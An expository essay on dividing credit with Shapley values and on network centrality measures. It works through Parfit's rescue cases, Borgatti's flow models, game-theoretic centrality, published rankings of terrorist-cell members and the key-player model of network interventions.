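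A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead, but not if they are still deciding. The commenter gave an example in which success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. After costs, one or two attempts yield a total of 2 on average, and three yield 1. If each team assumes that the others will try, it expects to add 1 at a cost of 2, so all three stay out and the total is 0. If each team compares its Shapley share of the benefit, 7/3, with its cost of 2, all three go ahead and the total is 1. To get 2, they need to agree on who stays out. This is a counterexample to Sempere's claim, supported by an informal proof, that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will also get the most good from their money overall.

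### Parfit's attempt to repair the shares

Parfit's rescue missions show that equal shares of the credit can lead a rescuer to join a mission that already has enough people, or to leave one that can't succeed without them. Before rejecting shares, Parfit tried to correct them by adding the changes a rescuer makes to the others' shares. If four rescuers are enough to save a hundred people, a fifth gets a share of 20 lives but lowers the other four shares from 25 to 20, for a total of zero. If all four are needed, each gets 25 and raises the other three shares from 0 to 25, for a total of 100. Both totals are leave-one-out effects.

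The same correction works for Shapley values. A's value is 5/3, and A's presence lowers B's value from 4 to 5/3 and raises C's from 2 to 8/3. Adding these changes to A's value gives 5/3 − 7/3 + 2/3 = 0, which is A's leave-one-out effect. The correction works for every member of every group because the values add up to the group's total both with and without that member.

Sempere replies that Shapley values give the right answers to Parfit's cases if the table includes what the rescuer could do elsewhere. In the first mission, any four people together save 100, and any smaller group that includes the rescuer deciding whether to leave saves 10. All five save 110 if that rescuer leaves and 100 if not. The rescuer's Shapley value is 28 for leaving and 26 for staying. In the second mission, it is 62.5 for staying and 50 for leaving to save 50 others. This method also gives the right answer to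 Ord's version of Alice's problem, with 12.5 for completing P and 10 for giving to Q.

These answers are correct because the table already reflects the difference in total lives saved. If only the whole group's value increases, every member's Shapley value rises by that increase divided by the number of members. In the first mission, going elsewhere saves 10 more lives and raises the rescuer's Shapley value by 10/5 = 2. In the second, staying saves 50 more and raises it by 50/4 = 12.5. A rescuer who knows the totals can therefore choose without calculating Shapley values.

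Parfit did not think that the effects of single acts were enough either. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed, neither shot alone made a difference. He says both people acted wrongly because together they harmed the victim, who would have lived if both had acted differently. For A and B, the corresponding figure is 6, the amount the team loses if both leave. Their Shapley values add up to only 10/3, so neither score gives the right answer for the pair.

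*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) uses Parfit's cases to argue against the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy when the boy's mother chose to use the bed net. A commenter responded that Wenar was asking how to share credit, while Parfit was asking how to choose an act. That distinction removes much of the disagreement. Both the donation and the mother's use of the net may have been necessary to save the boy, but that doesn't settle how much praise the donor and the mother each deserve.

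### Who counts as a player

Anyone dividing credit must decide who can receive a share. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* compares paying a person $100 to deliver life-saving medicine with paying a robot $100 to do the same. If only people can receive credit, using the robot looks twice as good, even though the patient survives in both cases.

Grouping the same people differently also changes the shares. In an example from Sempere, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which bring in another 500,000 people. The reminders would achieve nothing without the state's programme, so the charity and the state split the extra 500,000 vaccinations equally, and the charity gets 250,000. But if we count the state as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets one-eleventh of the 500,000, or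 about 45,000. Its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20. The charity's leave-one-out effect is 500,000 vaccinations under either grouping, at $0.20 each.

The agencies gain from being counted separately because the programme needs all of them, whereas members who can replace one another gain from being counted together. Sempere imagines a job that produces 100, with three qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The employer's Shapley value is 75, and each applicant's is 8.33. If the applicants acted as one player, they would get 50 between them instead of 25. In his second post, Sempere considers fixing a list of agents in advance, but he is reluctant to stop treating organisations as agents and notes that what counts as an agent isn't always clear.

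He also objects that the Shapley value ignores effort. Suppose a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. In one version, Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who provides all the money and work. In another, Pamela calls Anna, and they each provide half. If the project needed both people in each version, the Shapley value gives Peter half the credit, the same as Pamela. Counterfactual impact ignores effort too, since in both versions it credits each person with the full value of the project.

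Giving every necessary party equal credit can make saving a life look more expensive than it is. Suppose a $5,000 donation saves a life, but only because a charity does the work, an evaluator has researched it and a philosopher has popularised it. The donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life, which implies a price of $20,000 per life. Sempere defends this price by supposing that each of the four parties spends $5,000, so that saving another life would cost $20,000. That is correct if all four would have to spend again. If the research and publicity are already finished and the charity only needs funds, the next $5,000 saves a whole life, and a donor who believes the price is $20,000 may choose a worse use for the money.

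## What do centrality measures assume about a network?

The Shapley value requires a number for every coalition, while a centrality measure uses only which nodes in the network share an edge and sometimes how strong each edge is. Any assumption about how one member affects another therefore has to come from the formula that turns edges into scores.

The first users of centrality wanted to explain measurable results. According to *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt used it around 1950 to explain why some communication networks solved problems faster or with fewer errors than others, and why members saw some people as leaders.

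### Five measures on a line

The team's network is a line, A – C – B.

Degree centrality is the number of edges a node has, which is 2 for C and 1 each for A and B. Using it to measure influence assumes that a node influences only its direct contacts. Dividing the count by n − 1, the most edges a node can have in a network of n nodes, makes scores comparable across networks of different sizes.

Closeness centrality is the inverse of a node's average distance from the others, where the distance d(i, j) is the number of edges on a shortest path:

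closeness(i) = (n − 1) / Σ d(i, j)

C is one step from both colleagues and scores 2/2 = 1. A and B are each one step from C and two from each other, so each scores 2/3. The formula suits questions about how soon something arrives when it spreads to everyone by the shortest routes.

Betweenness centrality pictures traffic between every pair of nodes, with intermediaries who can delay it or change it. For each pair j and k, it takes the share of their shortest paths that run through i, and adds up the shares:

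betweenness(i) = Σ (shortest paths from j to k through i) / (all shortest paths from j to k)

A and B are the only pair that C can lie between, and their only shortest path runs through C, so C scores 1, while A and B score 0.

Eigenvector centrality gives a node credit for having well-connected neighbours. Each score is proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores:

λ × c(i) = Σ c(j), summed over the neighbours j of i

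Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of edges, which is √2 for the line. If A and B each score 1, C scores √2, or about 1.41. The scores of C's neighbours add up to 2, which is √2 times C's score, and A's only neighbour scores √2 times as much as A.

Katz-Bonacich centrality counts walks, which are routes that may revisit nodes and edges. A walk of length ℓ counts for δ^ℓ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, so influence can go back and forth but weakens at each step:

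Katz-Bonacich(i) = Σ δ^ℓ × (number of walks of length ℓ starting at i)

C has 2, 2, 4 and 4 walks of lengths one to four, and A has 1, 2, 2 and 4. With δ = 1/2, the full sums are 3 for C and 2 for A and B. Some versions include the walk of length zero, which adds 1 to every score. The sum is finite only if δ is less than 1/λ, about 0.71 here. A very small δ gives nearly the same ranking as degree, and a δ just below the limit gives nearly the same ranking as eigenvector centrality. In some economic models, Katz-Bonacich scores match people's equilibrium behaviour.

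All five measures rank C first, but they respond differently to a new edge. If A and B start working together directly, C's degree and closeness stay the same, but its betweenness falls from 1 to 0. In 1966 Gert Sabidussi proposed criteria for centrality measures, one of which is that adding an edge should never lower any node's centrality. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* points out that his criteria exclude most of the known measures, including betweenness.

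In larger networks, the measures often rank different members first. Michalak, Aadithya and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Computation of the Shapley Value for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality*, draw a network of 13 nodes in which v1 and v2 tie for the highest degree, with five edges each. Closeness ranks v8 first, and betweenness ranks v2 first. If the nodes were people and a disease were spreading among them, infecting v1 or v2 would expose the most people directly, infecting v8 would spread it fastest, and v2 would do most to pass it between other people. A health service would have to decide which of these effects it wanted to prevent before it could choose a ranking.

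### Parcels, banknotes and news

Linton Freeman, who standardised degree, closeness and betweenness in the 1970s, associated them with activity, independence and control respectively, according to *A measure of centrality based on the network efficiency*. Stephen Borgatti's *Centrality and network flow* (2005) describes more concretely what moves through a network and how. Things may travel by shortest paths, by paths that never revisit a node, by trails that never reuse an edge, or by unrestricted walks. They may be transferred, as when a parcel leaves one person and reaches the next, or copied, either to one person at a time, like gossip, or to all neighbours at once, like a broadcast.

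Borgatti argues that a centrality score predicts something that happens to a node, such as how often or how soon traffic reaches it, and that the prediction is right only for the kind of flow the formula assumes. In his simulations, the formulas gave wrong answers for other kinds of flow. He also concludes that the most common measures don't suit most of the flows researchers usually care about.

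The error can be large. For example, suppose there are two groups of four friends, and the members of each group all know one another. The only link between the groups is X, who knows one person in each.

| | X | X's two contacts | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Betweenness | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Average distance from the others | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.5 |
| Share of time holding a banknote | 7% | 14% | 11% |

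If every two people exchange a parcel by the shortest route, X handles 16 of the 28 parcels that other people exchange, as betweenness predicts. Now suppose a banknote circulates, and whoever has it gives it to a randomly chosen acquaintance. In the long run, the share of time each person holds it is proportional to their degree, so X has it least often. Ranking people by betweenness would put X first instead of last. News that everyone immediately passes on to all their acquaintances reaches each person by the shortest route, so average distance, and therefore closeness, gives the right order of arrival.

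Researchers have devised versions of betweenness for other kinds of flow. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes flow betweenness, which measures how much passes through a node when the network carries as much as it can between two others. Another version, by Mark Newman, assumes that traffic moves at random.

Even when all edges run both ways, a node may be better at sending influence than at receiving it, a difference that a single degree or closeness score per node cannot show. Luhtala, Kuikka and Kaski (2025), in *Network Centrality Metrics Based on Unrestricted Paths, Walks, and Cycles*, give the example of a triangle of nodes 1, 2 and 3, with node 4 attached to node 3. Influence crosses each edge with probability 1/2 and may circulate for up to five steps. It gets from node 1 to node 4 with probability 0.47, but from node 4 to node 1 with probability 0.36. Influence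 that starts at node 1 has more ways to circulate within the triangle, which gives it more chances to reach node 4.

### What the standard measures have in common

For all their different pictures of influence, the standard measures process information in the same way. Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi (2016), in *Centrality Measures in Networks*, first describe each node by a list of numbers, s(i, 1), s(i, 2) and so on. They then prove that four conditions leave only one form of score:

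score(i) = a × Σ δ^(ℓ − 1) × s(i, ℓ)

First, increasing a number in the list must never lower the score. Second, the score must not depend on members' names. Third, the score for the sum of two lists must equal the sum of their scores. Fourth, the formula must treat later entries like earlier ones, apart from a constant discount. Economists often make similar assumptions when they discount future consumption.

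| What s(i, ℓ) counts | Resulting measure |
|---|---|
| Neighbours, with no further entries | Degree |
| Nodes at distance ℓ, divided by ℓ | Closeness, in a version that averages 1/distance |
| Pairs at distance ℓ that i lies between, allowing for ties | Betweenness |
| Walks of length ℓ starting at i | Katz-Bonacich |

Eigenvector centrality fits as a limiting case, in which δ is above 1/λ and the formula counts longer and longer walks.

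Choosing among these measures therefore means choosing what to count. None of them can represent a kind of connection that is useful only in combination with another. For example, a broker might need both local clients and distant suppliers, and have no value with only one of them. A sum would still give credit for either alone, so Bloch and colleagues suggest trying formulas that multiply the entries. The additivity in their theorem applies to facts about one node's position, whereas Shapley's applies to games.

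Their theory also explains why the line gave such a clear result. Among trees, which are networks without loops, the measures are sure to agree only when all nodes at the same distance from the centre have the same degree, as in lines and stars. In any other tree, at least two of the measures rank some pair of nodes in opposite orders.

### Hundreds of measures

*How to choose the most appropriate centrality measure?* (Chebotarev and Gubanov, 2020) reports that researchers had proposed more than 250 centrality measures by 2020. The encyclopedia *Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) has entries for more than 300.

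Some centrality measures give odd results even on the simplest networks. Chebotarev and Gubanov discuss one that scores a node by adding up the degrees of all the other nodes, each divided by its distance from the node being scored. On the line, C in the middle gets 1 + 1 = 2, while A at one end gets 2 + 1/2 = 2.5, so the two ends outrank the middle. Yet this measure satisfied four of the six axioms in the study that introduced it, while betweenness satisfied only three.

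Chebotarev and Gubanov propose showing users a series of small networks, asking which of two nodes is more central, and discarding every measure that ranks the two nodes differently. They built such a questionnaire for 40 measures. It can find the measure that matches a specialist's intuitions, though the specialist may be wrong about how influence travels. If researchers have a detailed model of the process, a suitable measure may follow from its equations, as Chebotarev and Gubanov note, and that is a better reason to choose it than a match with intuition.

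The choice of measure matters less if the measures mostly agree. Bi, Jiao and Zhou (2025), in *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, compared 16 measures on 80 real networks using Kendall's τ, which is the share of node pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was about 0.55, so if there are no ties, two measures agree on about 78% of node pairs on average. The averages for individual pairs of measures ranged from 0.15 to 0.97. Degree and Katz centrality were in a group whose members all correlated above 0.7 with one another, and closeness and eigenvector centrality were in a group whose members correlated above 0.8. Betweenness was one of five measures that correlated only weakly with the rest.

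An earlier study of 212 networks found more agreement, with 97% of average correlations above 0.5. Bi and colleagues found more than 38% below 0.5, perhaps because they included newer measures designed on different principles. At least three of their 80 networks seem to appear twice under different names. Agreement also depends on the type of network. In simulations by Bloch and colleagues, correlations were usually between 0.8 and 1, but betweenness diverged from the other measures when a few nodes bridged two groups, as X does.

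High correlations between centrality measures let a quick count of edges replace a slow calculation, but they also make it harder to learn how influence works. If Katz centrality predicts which employees others listen to, and degree ranks the employees almost identically, the successful prediction is little evidence that influence travels along walks.

### Simulated epidemics

Researchers often test centrality measures by checking whether high-scoring nodes start large epidemics in a simulation. In the version Bi and colleagues used, each infected node has one chance to infect each susceptible neighbour, with probability β, and then recovers and cannot be infected again. A node's influence is the average number of nodes that become infected when it is the first case.

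On the line, one can work this out by hand. An epidemic that starts with C infects 1 + 2β people on average, and one that starts with A infects 1 + β + β². The difference is β − β². It is 0.25 when β is 1/2, but only 0.09 when β is 0.1 or 0.9. How much C's position matters thus depends on the infectiousness of the disease, which no centrality measure can find in the network. In larger networks β can also affect which measure does best. When β is very small, a disease rarely gets past the first case's neighbours, so degree is the best predictor. When β is very large, most people catch the disease wherever it starts. Bi and colleagues therefore set β near the threshold at which large outbreaks become possible, estimated as

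β = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees.

LocalRank, subgraph centrality and Katz centrality were the best measures for finding the single most influential node. LocalRank counts nodes within a few steps, and subgraph centrality counts walks that return to their starting point. When Bi and colleagues instead used each measure's highest-scoring nodes together as the first cases, the best measures were collective influence, cycle ratio and leverage centrality, which compares a node's degree with its neighbours' degrees. Collective influence had been among the worst at finding the single most influential node. Measures that did well on one task tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation of −0.42 between the rankings of the 16 measures on the two tasks.

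The explanation is that LocalRank and subgraph centrality tend to choose nodes from one dense part of the network, where the nodes would infect many of the same people. These nodes are like A and B in the team, who are both valuable but add nothing to each other. The measures that found good sets mostly chose nodes that were far apart, but distance wasn't enough on its own. Eccentricity, which scores a node by its distance from the farthest other node, also chose scattered nodes and did poorly.

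The simulation has a causal mechanism, which the scores lack. Making a node the first case is an intervention, and the rules of infection determine what follows, so the simulated outbreak size is a causal effect within the model. A good centrality measure approximates that effect quickly. Whether it is informative about a real outbreak depends on whether the disease spreads by those rules along those edges. Bi and colleagues ran the same epidemic on ant colonies, food webs and power grids. Ants can infect ants they meet, but power stations don't infect each other, so the power grid simulation tests the formulas without describing anything that happens in a real grid.

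### Observed ties and inferred ties

In a power grid, an edge is a cable that someone could cut. In a network of messages between colleagues or flights between airports, an edge shows at least that something travelled from one node to another. In the correlation networks common in psychology and neuroscience, an edge represents a statistical association between two variables, and nothing needs to pass between them.

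The method of drawing edges can change the centrality scores even if the underlying causes stay the same. Suppose activity in brain region 1 drives activity in region 2, which drives activity in region 3, and each driving region has a correlation of 0.8 with the region it drives. If the relationships are linear and the regions share no other influences, regions 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Drawing edges for correlations above 0.7 gives a line with region 2 in the middle, while a threshold of 0.5 gives a triangle, in which all three regions have the same centrality on every standard measure.

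Drawing edges only for correlations that remain after controlling for the other regions would restore the line here, but it can create false edges in other networks. If regions 1 and 3 both drive region 2 but don't affect each other, controlling for region 2 makes them correlated. When region 2 is highly active and region 1 is quiet, region 3 is probably active, because something must be driving region 2. The result is a triangle again, although nothing passes between regions 1 and 3. Edges in an observed network, such as messages between colleagues, record real exchanges, but they can also mislead, because two colleagues may exchange many messages without changing each other's work.

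### Missing nodes and edges

Most records of networks have gaps. If a survey of the team misses B, C's betweenness falls from 1 to 0 and C ties with A on every measure. If it misses C, A and B seem to have no connections.

Martin (2017), in *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures*, studied such losses in artificial networks of 1,000 nodes by deleting some of the nodes and comparing the rankings of the rest before and after. Even small losses lowered Kendall's τ by 0.1 to 0.2 in networks where most nodes had similar degrees. Martin's fitted equation for the average result is

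τ = 1.034 − b × √α

where α is the fraction of nodes missing at random, and b depends on the measure and the network. In one set of networks with similar degrees, b was 0.87 for eigenvector centrality, which makes τ about 0.76 when 10% of the nodes are missing and 0.42 when half are. In networks where a few nodes had far more edges than the rest, b was as low as 0.34 for closeness, so τ was still about 0.79 with half the nodes missing.

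Which nodes are missing also matters, such as when a whole department refuses to answer a survey. In the networks whose nodes had similar degrees, losing nodes from the same community damaged the rankings less than losing the same number at random. In some of the networks with more unequal degrees, losing nodes from the same community made closeness slightly less reliable. Martin also cites earlier work in which rankings suffered more when the missing nodes were central.

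Missing edges can distort betweenness much more than degree. Suppose that a record includes each edge with probability 1/2, independently of the others. If two people who don't know each other have five and four contacts, their recorded degrees will be in the right order only half the time. They will tie about a quarter of the time and be in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. With 20 and 10 contacts, the order is right about 95% of the time, so large differences in degree usually survive. But X's betweenness of 16 depends on two edges. The record includes both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise X's betweenness is zero.

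A researcher can test a ranking by deleting more edges at random and checking whether the same nodes still rank highest. This test is of little use when the missing edges are not missing at random. For example, if a survey lets people name at most five friends, it records the same number for someone with fifty friends as for someone with five.

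## What does the Shapley value add to network analysis?

A standard centrality measure scores each node separately, so it can miss nodes that matter only in combination. Michalak and colleagues show this with a 13-node network where v6, v7 and v8 each offer a route between the left and right sides. Vaccinating only one of the three would leave the other routes open to a disease, but vaccinating all three would stop it from crossing. Nodes can also share neighbours. In the same network, v1 and v2 have five neighbours each but only seven different neighbours in total.

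### Scoring groups instead of nodes

In 1999 Martin Everett and Stephen Borgatti extended the standard centrality measures to groups. Group degree is the number of nodes outside the group that are linked to at least one member. Group closeness uses the distance from each outside node to the nearest member, and group betweenness counts the shortest paths between outside nodes that pass through at least one member.

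Tarkowski and colleagues give an example in which spies intercept parcels that always travel by the shortest route. A single spy would do best at node a or node b, since 44 shortest paths run through each. But many of those paths run through both, so spies at a and b would cover only 56 paths. A spy at node c and another at either a or b would cover 80.

Group centrality identifies the best pair here, but it does not rank the individual nodes. We could put first the members of the best group, the members of the group with the highest average per node, or the nodes that add most to the groups they join, but these rules can give different rankings.

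The third rule leads to the Shapley value. A group centrality measure gives every coalition of nodes a number, so it can serve as a value function, and any semivalue can turn it into scores for individual nodes. Standard centrality measures are the special case that puts all the weight on the empty coalition, so each node gets credit only for its value on its own.

Other weights suit other problems. Suppose a security team finds and removes one of two spies. The other spy is equally likely to be at any other node, and any path it can reach remains unsafe. Removing a spy from c makes 24.75 paths safe on average, compared with 16.75 for a or b, even though more paths run through a and b. These averages are the semivalue that puts all its weight on coalitions of one other member.

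### The Myerson value

In 1977 the economist Roger Myerson combined games and networks differently. He started with an ordinary value function and assumed that members can cooperate only if a path within their coalition connects them. If the network splits a coalition into separate parts, the coalition's value is the sum of the parts' values. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game.

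For example, suppose a connected group produces the square of its size. On the line A – C – B, each member produces 1 alone, C produces 4 with either colleague, and all three produce 9. Without C, A and B are not connected, so they produce 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 4. C adds 1 when it arrives first, 3 when it arrives second and 7 when it arrives last. C's Myerson value is the average of these, 11/3, and A and B get 8/3 each. If everyone could cooperate directly, each member would get 3.

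Two conditions determine the Myerson value. The members of each connected part must share exactly what that part produces, and adding an edge must change the values of the two nodes it joins by the same amount. Without the edge between A and C, A would get 1, and C would get 2, half of what C produces with B. Adding the edge raises both values by 5/3. B's value also rises, from 2 to 8/3, though the new edge does not connect to B.

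In 2003 Gómez and colleagues proposed measuring a member's centrality as its Myerson value minus its Shapley value. The difference is what the member gains or loses because of its position. In the example it is 2/3 for C and −1/3 for each of A and B. Subtracting the Shapley value doesn't affect the ranking here, because it is the same for all three members, but it can when members differ in ability.

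The measure gives an odd result for the team's original table. When C is away, A and B are disconnected, so the restricted game gives them 2 + 2 = 4 instead of the 2 in the table. All three Myerson values are then 2, and C's centrality is 2 − 8/3 = −2/3, the lowest of the three, although C is in the middle. The sum of 4 is wrong because A and B duplicate each other's work whether or not they are in contact. Adding their separate values would make sense if they worked on separate things.

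### Counting the nodes within reach

Suri and Narahari (2008) wanted to choose people who could together influence as many others as possible, for instance in a marketing campaign. In their game, any set of nodes can form a coalition S, connected or not, and its value v(S) is the number of nodes that are in S or next to a member of S. When a game's value function comes from a network, as it does here, a node's Shapley value is a Shapley centrality.

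Suri and Narahari estimated the scores by sampling random orders, but Michalak and colleagues found an exact formula. They derived it by working out how often a node i, when it arrives, is the first to bring a node j within reach.

This can happen only if i is j itself or one of j's neighbours. It also requires that neither j nor any of its other neighbours arrived earlier, since j would then already be within reach. So i has to come first among j and its neighbours, a set of 1 + deg(j) nodes, where deg(j) is the degree of j. Each node in the set is equally likely to come first, so the probability is 1/(1 + deg(j)). The expected number of nodes that i brings within reach is the sum of these probabilities:

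Shapley centrality(i) = Σ 1/(1 + deg(j)), summed over i and its neighbours

On the line, C has degree 2, and A and B have degree 1. C scores 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 4/3, and A and B each score 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Averaging C's contribution over all orders of arrival gives the same score. C reaches three new nodes if it arrives first, one if second and none if last, for an average of 4/3.

The axioms also lead to the formula. For each node j, consider a smaller game in which a coalition gets 1 if it contains j or a neighbour of j, and 0 otherwise. In this game, j and its neighbours are interchangeable and all other nodes add nothing, so j and its neighbours share the 1 equally. The full game is the sum of these small games. Van den Brink and Gilles had used a similar rule in 2000 for networks in which some members dominate others. For each dominated member, those who dominate it share one point equally.

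A node therefore scores highly if it has many neighbours that have few neighbours themselves. This is why v1 and v2 get different scores, although both have degree 5. Two of v1's neighbours, v4 and v5, have no other connections, so each adds 1/2 to v1's score. All of v2's neighbours have at least one other connection, so none adds more than 1/3. The difference matters only if other nodes may also be in the coalition. For example, a company that could recruit only one person would reach five others through either v1 or v2.

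The formula requires only one pass through the nodes and edges. On a network of the power grid in the western United States, Michalak and colleagues computed the exact scores about 1,600 times faster than they could estimate them by random sampling with a 10% error margin. They also found fast exact methods for several related games. In one, a node outside the coalition counts as reached only if at least k of its neighbours are in the coalition, as when people adopt a product only after several friends have done so.

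That change can reverse a ranking. With k = 2 on the line, A and B together reach C, but C cannot reach either of them. C's score falls from 4/3 to 2/3, and A's and B's rise from 5/6 to 7/6. So choosing the right game requires knowing how influence works. In *Efficient Computation of Semivalues for Game-Theoretic Network Centrality*, Tarkowski, Szczepański and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that researchers do not widely agree on which of these measures suits which circumstances.

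### Ranking the members of terrorist networks

Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage (2013), in *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks*, used Shapley values to look for key people in two groups after their attacks. One was the cell of Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant group in Southeast Asia, that bombed Bali in 2002. The other was the 19 Al Qaeda hijackers of September 11, 2001.

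The Bali data came from Koschade (2006), in *A Social Network Analysis of Jemaah Islamiyah*. The network has 17 members, according to Szczepański (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*. Each edge has a weight for how often and how long two people interacted. A connected coalition of two or more people gets

v(S) = (number of edges within S) / (sum of their weights)

and any other coalition gets 0. The reasoning is that members of a cell must be able to communicate, but risk discovery if they communicate a lot. This ratio is simply 1 divided by the average weight of an edge, so it does not measure how much a coalition could do. Two people who rarely speak can have a higher value than the entire cell.

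*The Shapley group value* (2014) gives estimates of the resulting scores. Samudra is far ahead with 0.358, followed by Muklas with 0.048, Feri with 0.032, Azahari with 0.012 and Sarijo with 0.005. Samudra also ranked highest in Koschade's analysis with standard measures, together with Idris, who is not in the Shapley top five. Feri and Azahari rank higher by Shapley value than on the standard measures. Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues report in *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games* that both ranked low on those measures, though Feri was a suicide bomber and Azahari was the bomb expert considered the "brain" behind the operation.

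Their roles are the main outside evidence for the new ranking, but this evidence is fairly weak because it covers only two people, and researchers already knew who had done what. Azahari's score is only about a thirtieth of Samudra's, and it can't reflect his expertise because the value function contains no information about skills. A better test would be to list the key people before computing any scores and then count how many of them each measure identifies.

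Choosing several people to watch is a different problem from ranking them individually. *The Shapley group value* scores a group by treating it as a single player. Feri ranks above Azahari individually, but Samudra and Azahari score higher as a pair (0.392) than Samudra and Feri (0.350). Feri adds little to the pair because Samudra already has all of Feri's direct contacts.

For the hijackers, Lindelauf and colleagues gave each person a weight based on what was known about them. A connected coalition's value was the sum of its members' weights, and a disconnected coalition again got 0. This ranked Abdul Aziz Al-Omari first and Mohamed Atta sixth, although Atta led one of the four teams. Al-Omari was the only link between three other hijackers and the rest, so many coalitions had a value of 0 without him. When *The Shapley group value* added people who had supported the hijackers without taking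 part, Al-Omari dropped out of the top six and Atta rose to third.

A year after the first study, the same researchers and two colleagues published *Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (Husslage, Borm and colleagues, 2014), which changed the value function. In the original game, adding someone with no tie to a connected coalition reduced its value to 0, even though the others could still work together. The new function gave a disconnected coalition the value of its most effective connected part. Atta now ranked first, followed by Ziad Jarrah, Marwan Al-Shehhi, Nawaf Alhazmi and Hani Hanjour, and Al-Omari ranked seventh.

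The new top five includes the leaders of all four teams, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Husslage and colleagues based the weights on the official report into the attacks. They gave Atta and Jarrah the highest weight, 4, and Al-Shehhi 3, while most of the others got 1. These three rank highest partly because of what investigators had already concluded about them.

Husslage and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depended on the data. In 1,000 trials, they randomly added or removed up to four edges in the 33-edge network. The top five stayed the same in half of the trials and lost only one person in another quarter. Changing four people's weights at random usually replaced one of the top five. Raising the strength of a single edge from 1 to 4 could change the ranking more, because their formula multiplies a coalition's total weight by the strength of its strongest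 edge. In one case, this moved the two lowest-ranked hijackers into the top five. The ranking was therefore fairly stable when the data had small gaps, but much less stable when the rule for v changed.

These games also lack a shortcut like the formula for Suri and Narahari's game. Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues proved that computing the scores exactly is #P-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast method that works for all networks. Their algorithm saves time by examining only connected coalitions. It took 38 minutes on a 9/11 network of 36 people, and they estimated that a general method would need weeks.

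### A fair share of what?

The axioms guarantee a fair division of v(N), whatever v measures. In Suri and Narahari's game, v(N) is always n, the number of nodes, because the whole group includes every node. The scores of the team of three would therefore add up to 3 even if the team produced nothing. If edges stood for shared offices and only A and B shared one, all three members would have a Shapley centrality of 1, although C triples the output of any coalition it joins.

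A marginal contribution computed from a network is a causal effect only if the process works as the value function assumes. Suri and Narahari's game assumes that news told to one person reaches all of that person's contacts and nobody else. In the earlier example of two groups of four friends linked only by X, X scores 0.73 in this game, X's two contacts score 1.28 each, and the other six people score 0.95 each. X scores lowest because X has only two contacts, and each of them has other friends who could tell them the news. But vaccinating X would keep a disease from passing between the groups, while vaccinating any of the six who score 0.95 would not.

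The rankings of terrorists have the same limit. Samudra's high score means that coalitions in the recorded network tend to have a higher v with him than without him. An intelligence service cannot learn from the score whether arresting him would have prevented the bombing, since v does not include the bombing, and the others might have found new ways to communicate.

Even if v measures a real effect, a member's fair share can differ from the effect that member has. Suppose a coalition in the 13-node network gets 1 when it contains v6, v7 and v8, and 0 otherwise. Each of the three then has a Shapley value of 1/3, but vaccinating only one of them would not keep the disease from crossing.

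## When does centrality predict the effect of removing someone?

When someone leaves a group, the remaining members may change what they do, so predicting the effect of a removal requires a model of how they respond. In *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) proposed a model in which a centrality measure gives the exact effect. They used it to define the key player as the person whose removal lowers the group's total activity the most. Police might want to find such a person in a network of offenders.

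### Activity that spreads between neighbours

In the model, people choose how active to be, for example how much crime to commit or how hard to study, and activity pays better when their neighbours are active too. Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2021), in *Structural Interventions in Networks*, use a simple version. With equal starting incentives, person i chooses an activity level x(i) and receives

payoff(i) = x(i) − ½x(i)² + δ × x(i) × Σ x(j), summed over the neighbours j of i

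The first term is the benefit of being active, the second is a cost that rises faster and faster, and the third is the gain from having active neighbours. The number δ is the peer effect. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives i's best choice:

x(i) = 1 + δ × Σ x(j)

Someone with no neighbours chooses an activity level of 1, and each unit of a neighbour's activity adds δ to that choice. In equilibrium, everyone makes their best choice given what the others do. On the line A – C – B with δ = 1/2, C chooses 1 + ½(3 + 3) = 4, and A and B each choose 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, for a total of 10.

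These are the three people's Katz-Bonacich scores, in the version that includes the walk of length zero. This follows from repeatedly replacing each neighbour's activity in the equation with that neighbour's own equation. Person i's activity becomes 1, plus δ for each neighbour, plus δ² for each walk of length two, and so on. If δ were above the line's limit of about 0.71, people would keep raising one another's activity without end.

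### How much total activity falls

| Removed | A | C | B | Total | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | – |
| C | – alone, 1 | – | alone, 1 | 2 | 8 |
| A | – | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Removing C eliminates C's own 4 units and also lowers A and B from 3 to 1 each. Ballester and colleagues proved that the fall equals a new measure, which they called intercentrality:

intercentrality(i) = b(i)² / m(i, i)

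Here b(i) is i's Katz-Bonacich score, and m(i, i) is the part of that score from walks that end back at i, including the walk of length zero. For C, m is 2 and the formula gives 16/2 = 8. For A, m is 1.5 and the result is 9/1.5 = 6.

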